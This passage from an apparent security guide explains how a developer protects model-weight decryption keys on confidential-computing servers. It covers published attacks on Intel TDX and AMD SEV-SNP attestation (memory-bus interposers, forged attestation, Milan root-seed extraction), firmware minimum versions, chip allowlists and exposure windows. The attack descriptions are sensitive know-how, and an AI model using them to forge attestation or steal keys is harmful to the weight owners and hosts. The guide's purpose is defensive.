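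The team extracted the platform's attestation secret from Intel machines with the status UpToDate, which is Intel's label for machines with all current security updates. With that secret, the researchers could sign any TDX attestation without running a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU attestation from a different computer, which let them run GPU workloads without protection. Requiring GPU evidence as well as CPU evidence therefore doesn't give a key service an independent second check if the CPU attestation is forged.

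The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD machines, even with ciphertext hiding on. This is a narrower result than the theft of the chip's attestation key, but it still matters for weights because a confidential VM uses a temporary private key to receive the data key. In another experiment, they attacked one node of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses Intel's older SGX technology. They extracted the private key with which the node receives shared secrets, and this gave them the network's master key. They did not attack a weight release on AMD, but a developer shouldn't assume that the VM's private key would stay secret under a similar attack.

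Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. AMD stated in its notice of 28 October 2025, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, that it planned no mitigations.

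De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed *DDRop* in September 2026. The attack exploits the missing freshness check. They built an interposer that makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor goes on using old data. They put the cost of parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker must visit the server once to install it, which takes minutes, and must also control the hypervisor and BIOS. The rest of the attack runs in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

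The team demonstrated two attacks on Intel TDX that matter for key release. In the first, the host switches a victim's VM into debug mode, copies its memory in plaintext and then restores the original state. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug flag, so if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is above 99%. The victim's attestation status does not change. The attack works under TDX's default memory protection, called logical integrity, but not under the optional cryptographic integrity mode.

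In the second demonstration, the attacker starts a VM with software of their choice and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a trusted image. This attack works in both modes. Requiring cryptographic integrity therefore makes it harder to read a genuine server's memory, but a host with an interposer could still pass off its own VM as the approved one and request the data key.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. The developer in the running example can therefore worry less about DDRop on the 100 rented AMD machines than on Intel ones, though TEE.fail remains a problem on both.

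The answers to questions 4 and 5 are no for these two attacks. A machine with an interposer can have current firmware, and someone with a stolen Intel key can sign a report listing any version, so neither raising the minimum security version nor waiting for a patch helps. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify where a machine is located, or that the key service accept only a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Such a list stops someone who has taken an attestation key from a chip bought elsewhere, but the owner of a listed machine can still attack it.

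### Slow leaks and flaws with special conditions

Some flaws reveal a little data at a time, or work only when the server is set up in a certain way. News reports about them often sound less urgent, but slow leaks are more dangerous than they appear because a data key is small. If a flaw lets an attacker read one chosen bit per second from a confidential VM, copying the 1 TB weight file would take about 250,000 years, while copying the 256-bit data key would take a little over four minutes.

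The StackWarp attack shows why a flaw that affects only integrity also needs a full triage. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how software on the host can change the stack pointer, a register that holds the address of the top of the stack, where a running program keeps return addresses and local data. Without needing to read the VM's memory, the attacker can disturb programs inside the VM to run code there and uncover secrets. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reported that the method can recover an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw medium, with a severity score of 4.6. That score is for customers in general, few of whom keep a secret as valuable as a model's data key in a VM on someone else's server.

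StackWarp requires hyperthreading, which lets two threads share one processor core, because the attacker has to run a thread beside the victim's. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, with fixes for some embedded chips scheduled for April 2026. One of the researchers advised operators to consider disabling hyperthreading for sensitive VMs until they had installed the updates. According to Giersfeld and colleagues, the owner of a confidential VM can choose at launch whether it runs with hyperthreading, and the attestation report includes that choice. A developer can therefore check the setting without trusting the host, and the release policy could refuse VMs that allow hyperthreading.

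Other conditions are harder to check. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) presented an attack in which the hypervisor chooses data, has the hardware encrypt it, and compares the result with a VM's encrypted secrets to learn what they are. Ciphertext hiding should make such attacks much harder, and AMD supports it on Zen 5. Developers with older machines probably have to rely on whatever firmware fixes exist.

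When the published evidence doesn't establish how fast a leak works, it is safest to assume that a 32-byte key will get out. A developer can relax that assumption if the attack needs something the approved image prevents, such as a particular program running inside the VM.

### GPU flaws and Intel TDX in 2026

The most publicized GPU flaw of 2026 has limited relevance to large models. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reported that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech corrupted graphics memory by accessing it repeatedly. In some cases they could then reach both GPU and CPU memory, without physical access to the machine. Error correction only slowed the attack, but a setting that restricts which memory a device can reach (the IOMMU) helped. The team demonstrated the attack on RTX 3060 and A6000 cards, which use GDDR6 memory.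 NVIDIA's H100 uses a different type of memory, and the tests did not involve confidential VMs. A developer whose policy accepts only H100s can keep releasing keys, but should watch for follow-up research, since other GPUs may also be vulnerable.

After Mior, it would be a mistake for the developer to move the rented servers from AMD's SEV-SNP to Intel's TDX only because TDX has had fewer published breaks by malicious host software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that DDRop does more damage to TDX than to SEV-SNP, and that the researchers behind it describe it as the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. The shorter list of Intel flaws also partly reflects that researchers find AMD easier to study. Schlüter and colleagues first considered both companies for Fabricked, but gave up on Intel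 because its checks are proprietary and undocumented.

### The dispute over physical attacks

In its notice on TEE.fail, AMD justifies doing nothing on the grounds that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reported that AMD and Intel took the same position on DDRop. The companies acknowledge that the attacks work, but consider data centre operators responsible for keeping unauthorised people away from the machines.

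This position has some merit. AMD's published description of SEV-SNP already excluded physical attacks, so the company isn't withdrawing a promise. Omitting the protections also allows the larger encrypted memory that large models need. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX design on personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel switched to weaker encryption to try to raise that limit to 1 TB. The running example's weight file would not fit in 512 MB.

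Researchers reply that confidential computing exists to protect data "even from the cloud provider", as De Meulemeester and colleagues put it. The operator's staff can walk up to the server, so excluding physical attacks leaves out the people the customer most wanted to guard against. The researchers also list supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways to reach a machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in blockchain projects that let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. Some of these projects had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but that defence is much weaker now that researchers can build interposers from a few hundred dollars' worth of parts.

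The two sides are closer than they sound on what a customer should do, since Chuang and colleagues themselves advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. They disagree mostly about whether vendors and cloud companies have led customers to expect more. For the owner of model weights, the vendor's threat model is mainly useful for predicting who will deal with which attacks. AMD treats the hypervisor and BIOS as hostile, so it fixes Fabricked and Mior. It excludes physical attacks, so the developer has to handle TEE.fail and DDRop by choosing where keys may go.

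### One attack, two buildings

The same attack can call for opposite decisions about the 300 servers in the developer's own guarded data centre and the 100 rented machines.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its software. In its own building, the developer controls who reaches the racks and can check visitor records, open any servers that people have worked on and look for unfamiliar hardware. Continuing to release keys there is reasonable, provided that the key service accepts only the developer's own processors. Otherwise, an attacker could use a machine somewhere else, and the building's security would hardly matter. The risk is lower in the developer's own building, but insiders and tampered deliveries remain possible.

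A technician at the hosting company may already have the access that TEE.fail requires, or need only one colleague's help to get it. The developer can't open the servers to check for an interposer, and attestation gives the same result with or without one, so the developer's decision depends on how far it trusts the company. A large cloud provider that separates the people who handle hardware from those who administer hosts is likely to be safer than a small reseller whose data center the developer has never seen. If the developer has no evidence of such controls, it should stop sending the data key there.

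Mior leads to a similar split for a different reason. In the developer's own data centre, an attacker would have to break in to control the hypervisor and the BIOS, so the developer can install the fix when it becomes available and look for signs of a break-in. At the hosting company, staff have that control as part of their job. If the developer suspended the 100 rented machines on 13 November and the host installed a complete fix on 31 December, a quarter of all servers would be out of use for 48 days, a loss of 4,800 machine-days. Some developers will find that loss too great. They could keep a smaller or less valuable model on the rented machines and serve the main one from their own building.

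### Choosing a response

When the first reports are unclear, briefly suspending key release to the affected machines while somebody answers the five questions usually risks less harm than continuing it. If the suspension proves unnecessary, the developer can resume release an hour later, and servers that already hold the data key keep running in the meantime. If 2% of the 400 servers restart each day, a six-hour suspension would keep about two of them from reloading the model. But the developer can't take back a key it has released to a hostile machine. Suspension doesn't remove the key from a suspect server that is already running, so the developer also has to decide whether to shut that server down.

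The table gives the response that the answers support. If an attack fits more than one row, the stricter response applies.

| Response | When it is right | Examples | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep releasing | The attack doesn't work on any hardware that the policy accepts, or it needs access that no likely attacker has | Rowhammer on RTX 3060 and A6000 cards, for a fleet of H100s; DDRop, for listed processors in a guarded building | Researchers extend the attack to other hardware, or the developer finds signs of an intruder |
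| Release only to patched machines | A fix is available, and attestation shows which machines have it | Fabricked and StackWarp, on rented AMD servers | A new attack works on the patched version |
| Suspend a provider or chip generation | The operator or another likely attacker has the necessary access, and a fix is missing, impossible or invisible to attestation | Mior on rented AMD servers until the complete fix arrives; TEE.fail at a host whose physical controls the developer can't verify | The fix arrives and raises a security version, or the developer gains good evidence of the host's controls |
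| Suspend everything | An outsider could forge a report that the key service accepts, or somebody appears to have used the attack against the developer | TEE.fail, if the policy accepts any genuine TDX machine and outsiders can reach the key service | The developer limits release to known processors in places it trusts and finds no sign of misuse |

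## Cutting off key release: raising the minimum version and excluding machines

Once the developer has decided that an attack matters, it has to change the release policy so that the key service stops releasing keys to the affected machines. If the chip maker has a fix and attestation shows whether a machine has installed it, the developer can raise the minimum security version. If an attacker can forge the version, the developer has to exclude individual chips or a whole processor generation instead. Neither change takes full effect immediately, because caches can retain the old policy and running servers still hold the data key.

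### From a bulletin to the release policy

When AMD fixes a flaw in SEV-SNP, it publishes a bulletin listing the firmware versions that contain the fix. Someone then has to copy those version numbers into the verifier's reference data, the values it compares attestation reports against, and make sure the release policy rejects any report that shows an older version. AMD's online key service supplies certificates and revocation lists, but it doesn't list which versions are safe.

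AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), bulletin number AMD-SB-3034, covers the flaw behind Fabricked. It gives these values for server processors, where 0x marks a hexadecimal number:

| Processors | Firmware package with the fix | Released | What the attestation report must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan, Zen 3) | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 2 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 0x1D (29), and mitigation bit 4 |
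| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 15 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 0x1C (28) |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin, Zen 5) | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 26 November 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 0x5 (5) |

Each processor generation numbers its versions separately, so the policy needs a minimum for each. A single minimum of 5 would accept a Milan chip 24 versions behind the fix, while a single minimum of 29 could refuse fully patched Genoa and Turin machines. Asad and colleagues warn that newer chips also arrange the version field differently to fit a fifth component, so software written for Milan could compare the wrong bytes on Turin.

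The extra bit for Milan probably belongs to the mitigation vectors, two fields that record which fixes were active when the VM started and which are active now. Asad and colleagues explain that these fields first appeared in version 5 of the attestation report, so a verifier that only understands older reports can't check them. AMD doesn't specify which field it means, so requiring the bit in both is safer. It also writes "mitigation bit = 4" without saying whether 4 is the bit's position or its value. Position seems more likely, because AMD uses the same wording for another bit that it defines by position, but a developer should test the rule on a machine known to have the fix.

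AMD does not say why it requires the bit only on Milan. One possible explanation is that the host can change the firmware version without installing the whole package. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a BIOS update that takes effect at the next boot and a live update that loads new SEV-SNP firmware into a running machine. A live update could raise the version number without replacing the old bootloader.

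A minimum version also goes out of date. The values above predate Mior and SKYFALL, which The Hacker News reported seven months later. AMD sometimes changes its bulletins after publication. In February 2025, it published AMD-SB-3019, about a microcode flaw that Google researchers had found, and two months later it added Zen 5 to the affected products. A developer who copied the February version without checking for updates would have had no minimum for its Zen 5 machines. Somebody should therefore keep checking each relevant bulletin for several months.

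### Fixes that a version number does not show

Some fixes don't appear in the version number. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, bulletin AMD-SB-3015 of December 2024, describes how memory modules that report more capacity than they have can let an attacker overwrite a confidential VM's memory. AMD's fix checks the memory when the server boots. If the check finishes and finds no problem, the firmware sets bit 5 of the attestation report's platform information field. The bit returns to 0 whenever the system resets.

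The fix also requires minimum firmware versions, 0x17 on Milan and 0x16 on Genoa. Firmware at these versions can run the memory check, but only the bit shows that the check has run since the last boot and that the memory passed. A server with current firmware and a tampered memory module would meet the minimum version but have the bit at 0, and a policy that compares only versions would send it the data key.

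The version number doesn't help with the flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD-SB-3033, 11 August 2026). The flaw could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but released fixes anyway. For server processors, it lists firmware packages and bit 5 but no minimum version, and notes that the Milan package didn't raise the bootloader's version.

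AMD introduced bit 5 in 2024, so a machine with the older fix may already set it without having the newer one. On Milan, Genoa and Turin, the same packages fix both this flaw and Fabricked. A developer can therefore require both bit 5 and the versions from AMD-SB-3034, which should cover both bulletins.

Status bits also give weaker proof than versions. The version determines which key the chip signs with, so old firmware can't simply report a newer one. A status bit doesn't affect the key, and an attacker who controls the firmware and has its signing key can set any bit. The bit is useful only if the policy also requires a version that the attacker's firmware can't sign for.

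The opposite error is refusing a machine that has the fix. For the microcode flaw in AMD-SB-3019, AMD says attestation can show the fix only after a BIOS update and a reboot. A host that has loaded the new microcode but hasn't rebooted may be protected and still fail the check.

An AMD report contains several version fields. Asad and colleagues describe what each one records, and the conditions below follow from their description:

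| Field in the report | What it records | What the policy should require |
|---|---|---|
| Reported version | The version whose key signed the report | At least the minimum for that processor series |
| Current version | The firmware running now | At least the minimum |
| Launch version | The firmware running when the VM started | At least the minimum, so that the VM didn't start on vulnerable firmware |
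| Committed version | The oldest firmware to which the host can return | At least the minimum, so that the host can't go back after it receives the key |
| Platform information | Settings and checks, including bit 5 | Bit 5 set, and any other settings the developer relies on |
| Mitigation vectors | Fixes active when the VM started and now | The bits that AMD's bulletins name |

The reported version can lag behind the current one. After an update, AMD needs time to publish certificates for the new version, and in the meantime the machine may sign with the old version's key. A patched server can therefore fail the check until its host raises the reported version. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the host can run a commit command that updates the reported version to match the installed firmware and prevents a return to an earlier committed version.

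### The equivalents at Intel and NVIDIA

Intel does more of the comparison for its customers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* uses the term TCB recovery for the process of adding newly signed components to the trusted computing base when the old ones need an update. Intel publishes signed reference data for each recovery, and the verifier uses it to turn a machine's version numbers into a status:

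| Status | Meaning | Suitable response for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has all the updates in the reference data | Release the key |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is current, but software in the VM must protect itself against a known flaw | Release only if the approved image has that protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The updates are in place, but a setting is weaker than Intel recommends | Refuse until somebody has checked the setting |
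| OutOfDate | Updates are missing | Refuse, apart from named exceptions with an end date |
| Revoked | Intel no longer trusts the platform's key | Refuse |

An UpToDate status can be misleading, because Intel's default reference data is a year behind. The "early" setting returns the newest data at once, while "standard", the default, waits 12 months after each recovery. The twentieth recovery, for example, began on 12 August 2025 for customers on the early setting. On the standard setting, machines without its updates could have kept the UpToDate status until about August 2026. A developer with valuable weights should use the early setting, or request a particular recovery by its number. Requesting by number is useful when a second recovery follows within the year and the developer wants to enforce the first while still installing the second.

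Intel's remote verification service also reports the date of the machine's trusted computing base and the security advisories that apply. Intel suggests that customers check the status first, then whether the date falls within an acceptable grace period, then the advisories. The advisory list is the least reliable of the three. During the twentieth recovery, Intel acknowledged that its verification library could omit advisories, although the status and date remained accurate. A policy that releases keys because a particular advisory is absent could therefore release them to a vulnerable machine.

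Reference data can also be too strict. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel explained that a mistake in Intel's service had caused attestation to require a more extensive update than some machines needed. The mistake affected only customers who used the early setting or had requested that recovery by number, because they received the newest requirements first. This is a reason to try new reference data on a few servers before the whole fleet depends on it.

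Intel also stops assessing processors for vulnerabilities when their servicing lifetime ends. From the next TCB recovery, machines with those processors can't get a positive status under the newest reference data. Before that, Intel issues a notice marking the end of regular updates, after which it may offer extended servicing for a fee. A developer who rents old Intel machines should ask whether the host has paid for extended servicing.

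After a change to firmware, drivers or the key-release software, NVIDIA tells operators in its documentation to confirm that the configuration is still supported and to update the reference values before releasing production keys. For a new VM image, it advises them to capture new measurements and keep the old ones for a rollback. After a security fix, operators should archive the old values and remove them from the verifier, because a verifier that still accepts them would release the key to the vulnerable image.

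### Why old firmware cannot sign as new firmware

Raising the minimum version would achieve little if a host could run old firmware and report a new version number. In AMD's earlier SEV designs, one fixed key signed every attestation, so an attacker who extracted it through old firmware could sign reports for any version. SEV-SNP prevents this with versioned keys, all derived from a single secret in the chip called the root seed.

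Shen and Qin describe the derivation on Milan. Versions run from 0 to 255. Call the root seed S₂₅₅ and apply a one-way hash function H repeatedly:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware at version v receives a value derived from Sᵥ, which is the root seed hashed 255 − v times, so S₂₉ takes 226 hashes and S₂₈ takes 227. Firmware at version 29 can compute S₂₈ with one more hash, but firmware at version 28 would have to reverse the hash to get S₂₉, which nobody knows how to do.

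This works in only one direction by design, so that a patched machine can keep signing with an older version's key while it waits for AMD's new certificates.

Milan repeats the process for the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The chip's built-in boot code hashes the root seed according to the bootloader's version, then adds a prefix of zeros and hashes once more. The result starts the SEV-SNP firmware's chain, and the result of that chain starts the microcode's chain in the same way.

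Because of this order, the policy needs a minimum for every component. An attacker who controls an old bootloader has the starting point of the firmware's chain and can compute the key for any SEV-SNP firmware version paired with that bootloader. A policy that checks only the firmware version, the one value in AMD-SB-3034, would accept a report forged with that key. The policy should therefore also require at least the bootloader version that ships with the fixed package.

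It also makes AMD's note in AMD-SB-3033 more important. If someone used that flaw to obtain the bootloader's secret on a Milan machine, the update would not have changed the secret, because the bootloader's version stayed the same. AMD doesn't say whether the flaw exposes that secret. The attack needs physical access, which a host that had a Milan server before December 2025 could have had.

### Milan chips that can claim any version

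This protection fails on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin developed the software-only theft of Milan's chip secret that Asad and colleagues mention. They published it in May 2026 and tested it on an EPYC 7413 processor. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, and a hosting company normally has both. With the root seed, the attacker can sign any report as that chip.

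The attack starts by reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware. AMD fixed the flaw in that firmware in 2021, but the boot code inside the chip can't be changed and still accepts the old version. A second weakness, missing write protection on the fuses that hold the seed, then exposes the seed. Shen and Qin have published their code, so attackers don't have to repeat the research.

The researchers reported the first part of the attack to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the extraction of the seed on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe any action was necessary. It reasoned that an attacker must first carry out the earlier MilanLaunchy attack, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

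AMD is right that the attack needs old firmware, so a company that owns its Milan servers and controls who can replace their firmware faces little risk from outsiders. But a remote verifier can't know that a machine stayed on modern firmware. A hostile host can install the 2021 firmware, extract the seed, reinstall the current version and then attest as a fully patched server. AMD introduced versioned keys to stop this kind of rollback, so the need for old firmware doesn't answer the objection.

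An attacker who controls a Milan machine can forge both the version and the mitigation bit, so meeting the conditions in AMD-SB-3034 proves nothing about that machine. Shen and Qin's proposed improvements, such as write protection for the fuses and a different way of deriving keys, would require changes to the chip's design.

The developer has to refuse all Milan chips, at least on rented machines. The most reliable way is for the verifier to stop trusting Milan's intermediate certificate. AMD uses a separate one for each processor family, so the verifier will then refuse every report signed by a Milan chip. Checking the processor model written in the report is less reliable, because someone with the root seed can write anything there.

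AMD's alternative signing key for cloud providers, the VLEK, doesn't solve the problem. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed that it keeps for each provider, but Shen and Qin explain that the key reaches the machine through a channel protected by the ordinary attestation key. They conclude that the VLEK is only as secure as the key it replaces.

The developer may be able to keep its own Milan servers. Each chip has its own root seed, so a seed stolen from one can only sign as that chip. If the key service accepts only the Milan chips in the developer's guarded building, a seed stolen elsewhere can't be used to obtain keys. But if somebody else owned or handled a chip first, its seed may already have leaked, and the developer can't replace the seed because it is burned into the chip. The key service should therefore reject second-hand Milan processors.

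### Excluding single machines

AMD and Intel both publish lists of revoked certificates, and the verifier should check them at every key release. But a vendor can revoke a key only after somebody reports the theft, and the attacker can use it in the meantime. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that an organisation can act faster by revoking its own approval of a machine. A developer can do this by keeping a list of refused chip identifiers in the key service.

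A list of refused chips stops only machines that the developer already suspects. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors, which is stricter because it refuses every other chip. In the running example, this allowlist would have 400 entries. It works even against forged reports, because AMD's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. The list should contain chip identifiers rather than public attestation keys, because those keys change with every update to the trusted computing base.

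Allowlists need upkeep. When a technician replaces a failed processor, the server can't load the model until somebody adds the new chip. A provider that moves customers between machines has to give the developer the identifiers of every machine it might use. Some providers prefer the VLEK because its certificates don't reveal the chip, which Asad and colleagues describe as its main difference from the ordinary key, so a developer who wants to exclude individual machines should insist on the ordinary key.

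Several proposals have the operator vouch for its machines, so that the verifier can check who runs a chip without keeping its own list of chips. In TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, an organisation runs its own certificate authority and signs a certificate for each of its chip identifiers. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then confirms that the same identifier appears in a certificate from an organisation it trusts. Sakurai compares this with several alternatives:

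| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for cloud providers enrolled with it | AMD SEV-SNP | Its certificates don't identify the chip |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip (TPM) or a virtual one | Confidential VMs on hosts with a TPM | Signed TPM statements take about 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM adds its own weaknesses |
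| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that share a registry | Chips whose location members have verified | Members must verify the machine physically and approve it by majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own certificate authority | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | The verifier has to trust the organisation's physical security |

TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on Intel TDX, or 36% of the time the ordinary check took. The delay is negligible for a server that is about to load 1 TB of weights. Sakurai couldn't measure the added time as precisely on AMD because the comparison program was written in a different language, but verification took less than 10 milliseconds. The Arm tests ran on an emulator because no production hardware existed.

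None of these mechanisms protects the weights from the organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach that organisation's servers. A certificate from the hosting company shows that the 100 rented machines belong to it, but adds nothing if the developer doubts the company itself. The certificate would mainly spare the developer from updating its list whenever the company swaps a server. With 100 machines, a plain list seems simpler and keeps the decision with the developer.

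### The order of work

If no likely attacker can use the flaw yet, the developer can move the fleet to the new minimum version in four steps. If an attacker may already be able to use it, the developer should first suspend key release to the affected machines, then use the same steps to readmit them.

1. **Patch.** Install the fixed firmware and reboot. On AMD machines, the host should also run the commit command once the new firmware works, because a machine that hasn't committed can still return to the old version. The VM has to start again after the reboot, so each patched server passes through attestation at that point.
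2. **Confirm by attestation.** Collect a fresh report from every server and compare it with the new policy while the old policy is still in force. Don't rely on the host's record of installed updates. Intel's *Encountered Error* describes machines that still failed attestation as out of date after their owners had applied a TCB recovery. The remedy was a newer BIOS and a reset of the SGX settings. If many servers fail for the same reason, the reference data may be at fault.
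3. **Raise the minimum.** Update the verifier and the key service, then test both outcomes: a patched machine should receive the key, and a machine with old firmware should not. NVIDIA recommends such positive and negative tests after any change to the verifier or the key service, along with a check that the events appear in the audit log.
4. **Drain.** Stop sending work to the servers that don't meet the new minimum, let them finish the requests they have, and shut down their VMs. Draining limits how long a vulnerable machine holds the data key.

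Raising the minimum before confirming the patches can itself cause an outage. Suppose all 400 servers have the fix, but 150 still sign with the old version's key because nobody ran the commit command. Each of those 150 would keep serving requests until it restarted, then fail to reload the model. Staff might spend hours looking for a fault in the model or the network before checking the firmware settings.

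Some verification software comes with a permissive development policy that accepts out-of-date machines. The negative test in step 3 would show whether that policy is still on in production. The test should cover every path to the data key, including test environments and backup regions, because an attacker needs only one path that still uses the old minimum version.

NVIDIA asks a developer that stops key release in an emergency to record who stopped it, why, what was affected and how recovery will be approved. Recording the approval process helps prevent an engineer under pressure during an outage from restoring key release without checking whether the original reason for stopping it still applies.

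### What keeps access alive after the policy changes

A changed policy governs new decisions, while earlier decisions can stay valid in several places:

- **Cached attestation results.** Many systems have one service verify the attestation and issue a signed token, which other services then accept without looking at the report. Sakurai describes SPIRE, a system that issues identities to software, as working this way. A token that a machine received just before the cut-off remains good until it expires.
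- **Cached reference data.** A verifier may keep its copy of Intel's data for days. With the standard setting, even a fresh copy doesn't enforce a recovery until 12 months after it began.
- **Propagation inside the key service.** A service that runs in several regions takes time to pass a change to all of them. Few services publish figures for release policies, but the documented delays for related key changes, from up to an hour at OpenAI to a day or more at Microsoft, are long enough to matter.
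- **Cached data keys.** A loader or a local key agent may keep the data key so that the server can restart while the key service is unavailable. Such a cache may never ask the key service again. If it sits outside the confidential VM, the host can read it.
- **Servers that already hold the key.** They need no further release until they restart, which may be weeks away.

These delays add up. If the change takes an hour to reach every region and attestation tokens last eight hours, a machine could get a token from a region with the old policy just before the hour is up and use it to obtain the data key almost nine hours after the change. With 15-minute tokens, the last key release could come about an hour and a quarter after the change.

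The developer can shorten this further by having the key service reject any token issued before a cut-off time. The cut-off should be the moment when the last region began enforcing the new policy, because an earlier one would let through tokens that slower regions issued under the old policy. It also helps if the key service, as well as the verifier, checks the list of refused chips, so that a cached token can't bypass it.

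To measure how long the cut-off takes to reach every region, the developer can have an unpatched test machine keep requesting a harmless test key from each region until all of them refuse. The time of the last successful release is a better record of when the cut-off took effect than the time the new policy was saved.

### When half the fleet has no patch

Suppose 200 of the 400 servers lack the fix when AMD publishes a bulletin, and staff can patch 20 a day. The developer could raise the minimum version at once and leave the unpatched servers running. At the earlier rate of 2% restarting each day, about four of the 200 would restart on the first day and fail to reload the model. This would reduce capacity only slightly, but it would also do little for security because the other 196 would still hold the data key.

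Immediately draining all 200 vulnerable machines removes the key from them but halves capacity. Over the ten days of patching, the developer would lose 200 machine-days on the first day, 180 on the second and so on, for a total of 1,100. Keeping each machine running until its turn to be patched avoids that loss but leaves the key on vulnerable machines for the same 1,100 machine-days.

The risk of each of those machine-days depends on where the server is. If the 200 servers are the 100 rented ones and 100 in the developer's own data centre, the developer can drain the rented machines and patch its own over five days. This cuts capacity by a quarter at first and reduces the exposure to 300 machine-days, all in a building the developer controls. Each rented machine returns to service once it attests with the fix.

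Intel justifies grace periods by arguing that if machines became out of date the moment it enforced a recovery, a service might have to turn away a large share of its users because their computers hadn't had time to update. That is a good reason when the machines belong to thousands of customers, but a much weaker one for a developer that has 400 servers, knows where each one is and can schedule its update.

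A grace period also helps a malicious host. The host decides when to install the firmware, and a delay meant to keep a flaw open looks the same to the developer as one caused by a slow server maker or a busy maintenance team. The developer can use the dates in AMD's bulletins to help judge such excuses. AMD released the server fixes for Fabricked between 120 and 139 days before it published AMD-SB-3034. Even allowing for the time server makers need, a host that asked for another three months in April 2026 would have needed a specific explanation, such as a written notice from its server maker that the update did not exist yet.

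Grace periods also tend to grow because teams that need the capacity keep asking for extensions. The developer can limit this by having the key service enforce an end date and requiring someone who isn't responsible for capacity to approve any extension.

The exception should list the chips it covers. If the developer instead lowers the minimum version for everyone, any genuine chip with the old firmware can pass the check, including one an attacker bought for the purpose. Listing the 100 servers in the developer's own building gives those servers the same five days without letting the rented machines receive keys again.

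## Finding the key releases that an attack may have exposed

When the developer raises the minimum security version, vulnerable machines can no longer get the data key, but the key service may already have been sending it to them for months. Someone then has to decide which of those releases could have let an attacker take the key. That requires accurate dates for each machine and a record of the attestation evidence each machine presented when it received the key.

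### When the exposure window opens and closes

An exposure window applies to one key, one machine and one flaw. It opens when the key first reaches the machine with the flaw. It closes when somebody fixes the machine or the machine no longer holds the key, usually because the developer has shut down its VM. Publishing the flaw doesn't open the window, because the flaw was already there.

The dates on which an attack is reported, fixed and made public can be months apart. Fabricked, for example, lets a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory or forge its measurement. Schlüter and colleagues reported it to AMD in August 2025, on a day they don't specify. AMD released fixed firmware for its server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, but the public didn't learn what the firmware fixed until AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. That was 226 to 256 days after the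 report and 120 to 139 days after the firmware releases.

An attacker could have used the flaw during that time. The researchers worked partly from source code that AMD publishes, so somebody else could have found the flaw independently. From late November, anyone able to analyse the firmware could have compared the new version with the old one to look for the flaw. After 14 April, the researchers' code was public. The chance of an attack probably rose at each of these points, but it was never zero, so the developer can't ignore the early releases.

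An attack may have exposed a key even if the VM holding it ran only briefly on a vulnerable machine. In 1,006 experiments, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.59 milliseconds to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, including failed attempts, which the VM could not detect. A server that held the data key for ten minutes before it crashed therefore belongs in the review.

In the running example, suppose the key service first sent the data key to the 100 rented machines on 1 September 2025, and the hosting company patched all of them on 15 January 2026. The exposure window is 136 days. If the developer begins its review on 14 April, the release log must reach back 225 days to include the first release. All 100 machines were already patched on publication day, so a developer who checked them only as they were that day would wrongly conclude that the key was safe.

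The patch stops the attack from reading memory on those 100 machines, but forged requests from unpatched AMD servers elsewhere can still succeed until the developer raises the minimum security version. The review therefore has to cover every key release up to when the last region began enforcing the new minimum.

### Dating the end of the window

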